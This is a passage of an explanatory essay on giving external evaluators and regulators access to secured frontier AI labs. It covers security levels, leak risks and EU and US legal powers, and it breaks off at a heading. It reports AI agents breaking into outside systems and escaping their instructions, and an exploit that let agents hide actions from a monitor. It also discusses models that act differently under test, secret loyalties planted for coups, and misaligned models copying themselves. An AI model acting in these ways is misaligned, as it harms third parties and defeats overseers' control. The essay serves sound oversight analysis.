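# Giving external overseers access to highly secured AI labs

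## Secured AI labs and the people who oversee them

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services want the labs' models, code and plans, so the labs guard them with locked data centres, encryption and limits on what each employee can see. A secured lab is an AI developer that protects these assets against well-resourced attackers, including states and its own staff. An overseer is any person or body outside the lab's chain of command that examines it, such as a government institute, regulator, auditor or independent evaluator.

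Those protections cover most of what an overseer wants to examine. How much of a problem that is depends on what the lab is protecting.

### What a lab protects

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues and published by the American research institute RAND, is the standard account of how to guard them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. Running a stolen model takes computing power, at an estimated cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also takes knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and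 model weights, adds that a thief can remove the safety training the lab put in before release. The lab cannot take stolen weights back, and by 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked permanently. The defender's main advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes, so a lab can watch for large transfers and limit them.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, it collects the model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. American security agencies said in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to US models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies counted six firms, and the targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA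 Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

An engineer can memorize a model's architecture (its design before training begins) and training methods and carry them out of the building, and many more people need to know them than need to handle the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that this knowledge is held in code, documents, chat messages, experiments and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Someone who steals the methods still has no working model, but the methods help those who already have chips and data to catch up, and in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to build. An overseer who reads internal messages or sits among researchers will pick up some of this knowledge, whether or not the job requires it.

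The theft of an unreleased model can be more dangerous than the theft of a released one. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several kinds of model that labs keep for internal use: "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, versions with extra training in fields such as hacking, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Some internal models also have access to the systems on which the lab trains and runs its other models. These models are a good target for theft, and they are also a natural subject for oversight because the public knows least about them.

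Customer data matters for another reason: a leak harms the lab's users, and the lab cannot waive their privacy for them. Details of the security system have little value to a competitor but would greatly help someone trying to break in. RAND recommends that labs treat these details as sensitive in their own right from its fourth security level upwards.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its security levels on what different attackers can do. It interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and had the experts rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. It then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attacker had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack that the measure guards against. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

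| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers using untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, a modern cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, a log of visitors, mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
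| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 is wider than it looks in the table. An SL4 attacker runs this kind of operation more than a hundred times a year, while an SL5 attacker has singled out this target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

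The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought that no system would much hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. This disagreement affects overseers because each one who gets direct access to the weights adds to the count. RAND's 38 routes include "organizationally approved access", in the same group as bribery and extortion.

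A lab's level on this scale covers the theft of weights and little else. A lab could score well and still have its training methods leak through staff conversations, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate five-level scale for know-how.

### Where the labs stand in 2026

The levels that outsiders assign to the labs are estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, said that the labs do not state their level publicly. She guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have begun parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies in 2026 at roughly SL3, without giving a source. It does point to two controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that are closer to SL4: machines that run only approved programs, and caps on outgoing data. However,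 Anthropic enforces the caps in the network, and RAND would want them in the hardware.

The same essay describes three security incidents at Anthropic that spring. In March a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day the company opened the model to a small circle of partners. These incidents do not rule out an SL3 estimate for the protection of the weights, since the gaps were elsewhere. But RAND warned in 2024 that effort spent against one type of attack does not make up for a gap in another area.

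RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for the third level, designed to be introduced in stages over six to twelve months. In 2024, RAND called SL5 unachievable and thought that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises that view for data centres that only run finished models, and says they could be built today with proven technology. These data centres would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A research lab, where people change code all day, could hardly work under those conditions. For labs as a whole, Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could put it in place within six months of deciding to.

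Stated ambitions have also changed. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes a time when only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4. The labs have since revised their policies.

### Kinds of overseer

Governments have set up technical institutes that study frontier models. The 2026 findings of the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, supported the view that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a rapid advance in autonomous hacking. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, OpenAI said it would give CAISI's forerunner, the US AI Safety Institute, early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's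 *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so its questions have legal force, unlike a research institute's.

Independent evaluators are a third group. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code, as well as answering questions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff have had this access since October 2026. Apollo Research specialises in studying whether a model might work covertly against its developers.

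Commercial firms also do this work. Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The security company Irregular has helped shape the standards. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

According to Infobae, Anthropic has said that an outside evaluator of frontier models should have four things: the expertise to judge what a system can do, financial and operational independence from the company, access to the model's training and safeguards as well as the model itself, and freedom to publish. An evaluator can supply its own expertise and funding, but the lab controls its access and sets the terms on which it can publish.

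### Four jobs

Testing a model means finding out what it can do and what it tends to do. The tester needs at least a way to send the model questions and read the answers, and often does not need to enter the building. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrow reviews for Anthropic. In June 2026, a presidential order invited developers to voluntarily hand over certain models to the US government for this kind of testing, for up to 30 days before release to other partners, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains. A test can mislead if the model behaves well only because it is being tested, and Anthropic counts the ability to spot this as part of an evaluator's expertise.

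An auditor compares what a lab does with what it has promised, or with an outside standard, and needs access to records and staff who will talk. Transluce, a research lab, has agreed to review OpenAI's own tests of whether its trained models behave as intended and look for what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* instead grades AI companies on safety from the outside. Anthropic came first, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company can raise this kind of grade by disclosing more, but it takes an auditor with inside access to check whether the disclosures are true.

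Inspecting a site means going there to check physical facts, such as which machines are in a hall, what connects them to the outside and who can walk in, as nuclear inspectors do. At an AI lab, the site would usually be a data centre. The draft SL5 standard suggests what inspectors would look for: no external network connections, entrances that stop people from slipping in behind a colleague, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the weights. Inspectors could not verify any of these by querying a model.

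Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they depend on logs and the memories of the people involved, and they cannot choose what the lab recorded. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site, then six in total after two more invitations. That was enough time to produce findings they could publish, but there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

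Real engagements mix these jobs. Under an agreement of November 2026, Apollo Research is to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first is that strong evaluations do not bring out subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. Assessing this claim requires tests. The second is that training did not reward subversion, which requires an audit of training data and records. The third is that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. To check this, Apollo has to search the monitoring logs, like an investigator who does not yet know whether there was an incident. The fourth is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

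### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in led to a series of admissions about agents that had acted outside their instructions, including one that had hacked an Australian government website; when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called in June for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. In September he proposed bringing outside evaluators into the labs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These embedded evaluators work inside a lab for weeks or months with access close to an employee's, and Anthropic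 compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic brought in its METR team in October, and on 16 November OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, citing its commitments under that autumn's White House Accord. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, and Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the individual researchers and choose which of its staff they might speak to. Pressure to tighten security at the labs was growing in the same weeks. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) urged Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of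 leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

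## Why oversight and security pull against each other

Labs have to guard powerful AI, which means that fewer people know about it. Those few can hide misuse more easily, so outsiders need access. But each outsider with access might leak what they learn.

If all five claims are true, there is a reason to let overseers in and a reason to keep them out, and both get stronger as the models improve. But most of the claims are true only in a narrower form, and the narrower claims conflict less.

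### Guarding powerful AI

The best objection to RAND's case for guarding weights is that security can help concentrate power, a danger that overseers then have to detect. If a lab guards a model perfectly, nobody else has it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group might use AI to seize power, recommends that labs share their frontier systems with several parties so that no single group has exclusive use of them.

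A lab can let a government institute use a model over a network while keeping the weights on its own servers. The weights, the details of the security system and the most dangerous know-how still need strict protection. Other facts need much less protection: that a model exists, roughly what it can do, and who is using it. These facts are a large part of what an overseer wants to know.

A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a new training method that makes a model much better at programming but also teaches it to cheat on tests would be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

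### Fewer people in the know

Some of RAND's experts wanted very short access lists, which supports the claim that security reduces the number of people who know a secret. But security also creates records. A lab with access logs, an insider-threat programme and a rule that two people must approve each sensitive step has more evidence of what its staff do than a careless lab does.

However, the lab owns those records, and the security staff who read them answer to its leaders. The records can also have gaps that the lab has not noticed. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds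 of their actions from being monitored.

Security measures also differ in how much they hide from a lab's own staff. If a lab stops most employees from copying the weights, they can still see that the model exists, ask what it is for and object to the answer. Dividing staff into closed projects takes away most employees' chance to notice what happens in other projects, so it is much more useful than locked weights to someone with something to hide.

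### Insider power grabs

In an insider power grab, a lab's own leaders or staff use its AI to gain power unlawfully or without accountability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that people who want to seize power have always needed help. They need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and any of these people can refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems can do this work, the plotters need fewer people to cooperate.

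They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military leader could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that behave normally in testing but have secret loyalties. One of their examples is a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Finally, a few senior people could keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons development.

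Secrecy makes it easier to give a model a secret loyalty or to keep a model for one group's exclusive use. To create a secret loyalty, someone has to tamper with the model's training without colleagues noticing. They are more likely to be caught if hundreds of people can read the training data than if only five can. If the lab then uses the model to help build its successors, the model may pass the loyalty on. Exclusive use is easier to maintain when few employees know what the model can do.

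Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a related concern about internal deployment, a lab's use of its own models on its own work. A model with goals its developers did not intend might gain influence over the lab's research, and a company might gain great power without anyone outside noticing. A model kept inside the lab lacks the thousands of users who can find out what a released model does. The law does not fully make up for this, because some rules for frontier AI apply only to released models, and others exempt research without making clear where research ends and ordinary internal use begins.

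The evidence that lab leaders would do any of this is thin. *AI-Enabled Coups* mostly argues about what more capable AI would make possible, and the known incidents of 2026 involved agents that exceeded their instructions, not executives who plotted. But the incidents show how hard it can be to find out what happened inside a lab. Reuters reports that when METR and Redwood investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Whatever the reason for the gaps, investigators who knew less about what to expect might have missed them.

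A more direct objection is that tight security prevents insider misuse, which is right about most of the staff but much less convincing about the few at the top who run the security system. An engineer who wants to plant a secret loyalty will find it harder if two colleagues have to approve every change to the training data. But the people who run the system can grant exceptions, decide who joins a closed project and control what the logs record, so security makes their misuse easier to hide. An overseer usually has to negotiate access with these same people.

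### Why outsiders have to see in

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the fullest case that external evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the lab may have used it internally for a long time, and a misaligned model might already have started an unauthorised copy of itself or tried to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how the lab runs the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Evaluators can learn little about either by testing the finished model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the post.

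Someone needs to check what a lab does, but that person does not have to come from outside. A lab could strengthen its internal audit team, give its board more information and protect employees who report wrongdoing. These people already know the systems, and most already have access, so relying on them adds little or no risk of a leak. They may also be quicker and better than an outsider at finding ordinary failures, such as a monitor that does not cover every agent.

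Internal overseers are a poor safeguard against power grabs by insiders. An internal auditor reports, directly or indirectly, to the people whose conduct is in question. A board is formally independent but depends on managers for most of what it knows. At least one body outside the chain of command has to be able to check what the leaders say.

Letting outsiders in does not guarantee that they see enough. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out in October 2026 that the new arrangements were voluntary and left the companies considerable control over which risks outsiders investigated. An overseer may also be captured and begin to serve the lab's interests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the value of embedded evaluators depends on their access, their resources and how much weight their findings carry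 in the lab's decisions. It proposes that they test specific safety claims made by the developer, as Apollo's team is to do at OpenAI. An evaluator who does this needs deep access to whatever bears on the claim, but not to the rest of the lab.

### Leak paths

A leak path is a route by which protected information leaves the lab and reaches someone the lab has not authorised to have it. Showing a document to an approved overseer is therefore not a leak, but it gives the document another place to leak from. There are six types of leak path.

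Someone with access to a lab's information can leak it deliberately. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe two cases in which labs lost control of models after sharing them. The French developer Mistral gave a few other companies a full copy of a large model, which leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee at one of them. Meta had planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the companies in the Mistral case were business partners, not auditors, but they consider the case relevant because an auditor with a copy of the weights could leak them in the same way.

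An evaluator might also be coerced into leaking secrets, through blackmail or a foreign government's threats against their relatives. An honest evaluator is less likely to sell secrets, but honesty is little protection against coercion.

People can leak secrets by accident when they send a file to the wrong address, talk too freely at dinner or misconfigure a website. The existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became public through a misconfigured website.

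In a break-in, an attacker takes the information from a computer or a building without help from anyone who has access. The attacker does not care whether the computer belongs to the lab or to an overseer.

Leaks by inference are harder to recognise, because each published fact may be harmless on its own. An evaluator's report might give a model's scores, the length of its answers and the cost of running the tests. A rival could combine these to estimate the model's size or guess how the lab trained it. Withholding the report would prevent this, but the public would not learn what the evaluator found.

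The last type is later employment at a rival, which mainly leaks know-how. Evaluators who change jobs take what they remember with them, and may use it without realising where it came from. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the AI companies feared evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors. Labs already run this risk with their own researchers.

A safeguard usually works on only some of these paths. Volkov and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure rooms, without phones or storage devices, or on laptops that can't connect to a drive or printer. An auditor could then take out only what they can read and remember, which would make weights much harder to steal. But these restrictions would do almost nothing to stop an auditor from sharing what they remember with a rival that hires them two years later.

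### How much risk six overseers add

The following sum is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that 3,000 insiders have access to some of a lab's protected information, and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year. The expected number of leaks per year is:

3,000 × 0.001 = 3

The lab now admits six overseers, the same number as METR has at Anthropic. If they leak at the same rate as everyone else, they add:

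6 × 0.001 = 0.006

The six overseers would add about one leak every 167 years, increasing the lab's expected total by 0.2%. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, from about 95%. On these numbers, a lab that already trusts 3,000 people would have trouble arguing that six more are too dangerous.

Overseers can also reduce the risk. In this example, they would offset their own leaks if their advice lowered the staff's leak rate by 0.2%. After the 2026 pilot, OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, although METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Those flaws concerned AI agents rather than human staff, but an agent that escapes monitoring might also be able to send data out.

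### Where the sum fails

The calculation treats every person as an average risk and every leak as equally bad. Most of the three expected leaks would probably be minor, such as a careless remark about a release date, but an overseer may see things that few employees see. The two researchers in the OpenAI pilot had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and within three weeks they knew a way around the company's monitoring. For six overseers to be as dangerous as the whole staff, each would have to be as dangerous as 500 average employees. That seems implausible for leaks in general, but for the most sensitive secrets, overseers should be compared only with the employees who have access to them. If only 30 people have direct access to the weights, they account for 0.03 expected leaks a year at the same rate. Six overseers with the same access would still add 0.006, an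 increase of 20%.

The sum also leaves out the risk of computer break-ins. An overseer who takes transcripts, notes or code back to the office creates a second copy, and a thief will go for whichever copy is easier to reach. If an evaluator's own systems had a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, which is another made-up number, this would add 0.02 expected leaks, more than three times as much as the six people. Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, though it believes that they exposed no sensitive information. OpenAI avoided much of this problem in the pilot by giving the researchers devices that never left its premises. But the researchers also wrote a 61-page internal report on weaknesses in the monitoring, which would be valuable to a thief wherever it was kept.

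The last problem is that one overseer may hold the secrets of several labs. There are few capable evaluators, and METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose one evaluator keeps material from four labs and again has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. The expected number of labs exposed per year is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, the same as if each lab had its own evaluator with the same security, but sharing an evaluator makes losses rarer and much larger. With four separate evaluators, the chance that at least one lab loses something in a given year is about 7.8%, and the chance that all four do is negligible. With one shared evaluator, there is a 2% chance that all four lose their secrets together.

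In practice the 2% would also rise, because a state that could get four labs' secrets from one office would put more effort into breaking into it. The state could also combine the best methods of all four labs. The shared evaluator therefore needs better security than any single client's material would justify, but it probably has less money to spend on it than any of its clients.

Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would help against a person who carries ideas between competitors. It would help less against a break-in if it applied only to individuals, because an organisation could send different staff to each lab and still store everything on the same systems. METR (2026) limits the damage an insider could do by letting its researchers view transcripts only from the models they are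 authorised to see, but an attacker who gained control of the system that enforces those permissions could bypass them. A strict ban on working for several labs would keep the labs' information separate, but it would also stop evaluators from comparing labs and spread a small number of experts even more thinly.

### What the argument establishes

Someone outside the chain of command has to be able to check the people who control a lab's secrets, and this adds some risk. It doesn't follow that the lab must choose between oversight and security. A lab can reasonably object to an overseer who wants to copy its weights onto an office server, but it has much weaker grounds for objecting to six people who read training records on the lab's own machines, when thousands of employees already have access to protected information. The risk depends less on the number of overseers than on what they see,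 where they store it, and whose secrets they store alongside it.

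## A legal right of access and access by invitation

How much an overseer sees depends heavily on whether the lab can refuse.

An overseer with a right to enter can inspect the lab in person, and can call on the courts or the police if the lab keeps it out. The EU's competition inspectors, for example, can enter a company's offices, copy its records and seal its rooms. A lab that is required to hire an auditor can still choose which one. A lab that is required to answer a regulator's questions must hand over what the regulator asks for, but the regulator sees only what the lab sends. A lab that invites an overseer in negotiates the terms, and can end the arrangement or decline to renew it.

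The differences matter most when the lab has something it does not want to show. Suppose a lab uses an unreleased model only for its own research, and an overseer who knows about the model asks to test it but is refused. Labs do have such models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 METR report in which the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

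### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a right to enter than any other regime in force. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it may require a provider (the Act's term for a developer) to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines.

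*Article 92* also lets the AI Office test the model itself. It may do so if the answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can then demand access over a network or by other technical means, including access to source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), this could include access to the model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the lab gives its own employees. But Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter a building by force, so the Commission can fine a lab that refuses entry but cannot force its way in.

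The AI Office can do the testing itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, for example from a scientific panel that has 60 members according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the lab or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify anyone, but they could count against evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which work with the labs by agreement. The lab may object to an expert and give reasons, but the Commission decides. OpenAI, by contrast, can in many cases approve the individual researchers who come in.

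Officials and experts must keep the lab's information confidential under Article 78, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission must also check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who doesn't maintain those arrangements.

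One provision, however, lets the Commission tell a lab to switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This is reasonable, because a lab that can read the test questions can prepare its model for them. But access logs are among the most basic protections in RAND's scheme, and without them a lab would find it hard to tell whether a thief was using an evaluator's account. The Commission could reduce this risk by having someone other than the lab keep the logs. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Any copy of a model's weights there would need protection as strong as the lab's.

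Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to give access to a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. A lab would gain little by stalling, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

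### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its tool of first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned the safety and security of models, including independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but an October headline, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two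 companies the Commission had asked for information. None of these requests was for access to a model.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A lab that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test its most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code gives an open call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. This is close to a duty to hire an auditor, although the lab takes it on voluntarily and chooses the evaluator. The Commission takes a lab's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

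### The refused model under EU law

A lab that refused to show its internal model would probably argue that the Act does not cover the model. The duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

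Pistillo leaves the question open but finds one counterargument the most persuasive. Under the same recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into one of the provider's own AI systems and puts that system into service. A lab would struggle to use a model for research without building it into a system, because the model needs access to code, data and computers. If staff in a lab's Paris office used an internal programming agent, the model behind it could then fall under the Act. The exemption for internal processes may not help the lab much, since a model that helps build the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. The lab's case would be stronger if it kept the model and all its output outside the EU.

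The Commission could test this by demanding access and fining the lab if it refused. Before imposing a fine, it would have to send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The lab could then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine and would probably have to decide whether the Act covers the model. A case like this could take years, and nothing in the procedure would physically give inspectors access to the model in the meantime.

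The Commission's other remedies also suit released models better than internal ones. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which achieves little if the model was never on sale. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a lab that blocks the evaluation prevents the finding needed to justify them. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures if there appears to be an infringement. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, and it is unclear whether the Commission could order a lab to stop using one internally.

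### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, clearly covers the refused model. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of those assessments. But the law gives the office no right to test the model, so a lab that files an accurate summary can turn an inspector away without violating SB 53. The lab decides what goes into the summary, and the office has to take much of it on trust. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to file a summary or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

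California's lawsuit against OpenAI may give the state more access, because in American civil cases each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. The state could obtain records about an internal model this way, but only if they bear on the claims, and usually only after something has gone wrong.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on what developers report about themselves, as California's law does. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

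Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Unlike a state office reading summaries, an auditor can compare the lab's account with its records. If the lab refused to show the auditor its internal model, the auditor could decline to confirm that the lab's safety measures covered it, and the refusal would itself become a finding. How much this would hurt the lab depends on whether the audit has to cover internal models and on who reads the result. The audits could not help with the refused model in December 2026, because the first was still more than a year away.

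Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. A lab could still have refused to show its certifier a model, but it would have risked losing its certificate and the legal protection. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. This might have improved audits, but it would not have obliged a lab to show an auditor anything.

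### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal for audits is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, so how it treats internal models could matter more than anything in California's law.

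In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it. Democrats won both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, lists frontier model safety among the subjects for the Congress that meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see a mandate from voters to act on AI but say it is unclear what form this will take.

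Two other proposals would give outsiders stronger rights. One, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release and information about their training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If only a release triggers the review, a model that stays inside the lab might never be reviewed.

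Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to solving the problem. It would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. An investigator could demand to see an internal model involved in an incident, whether or not the lab planned to release it. But the framework is an outline, and its audits before release would leave the same gap as the NSA review.

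### Access by consent

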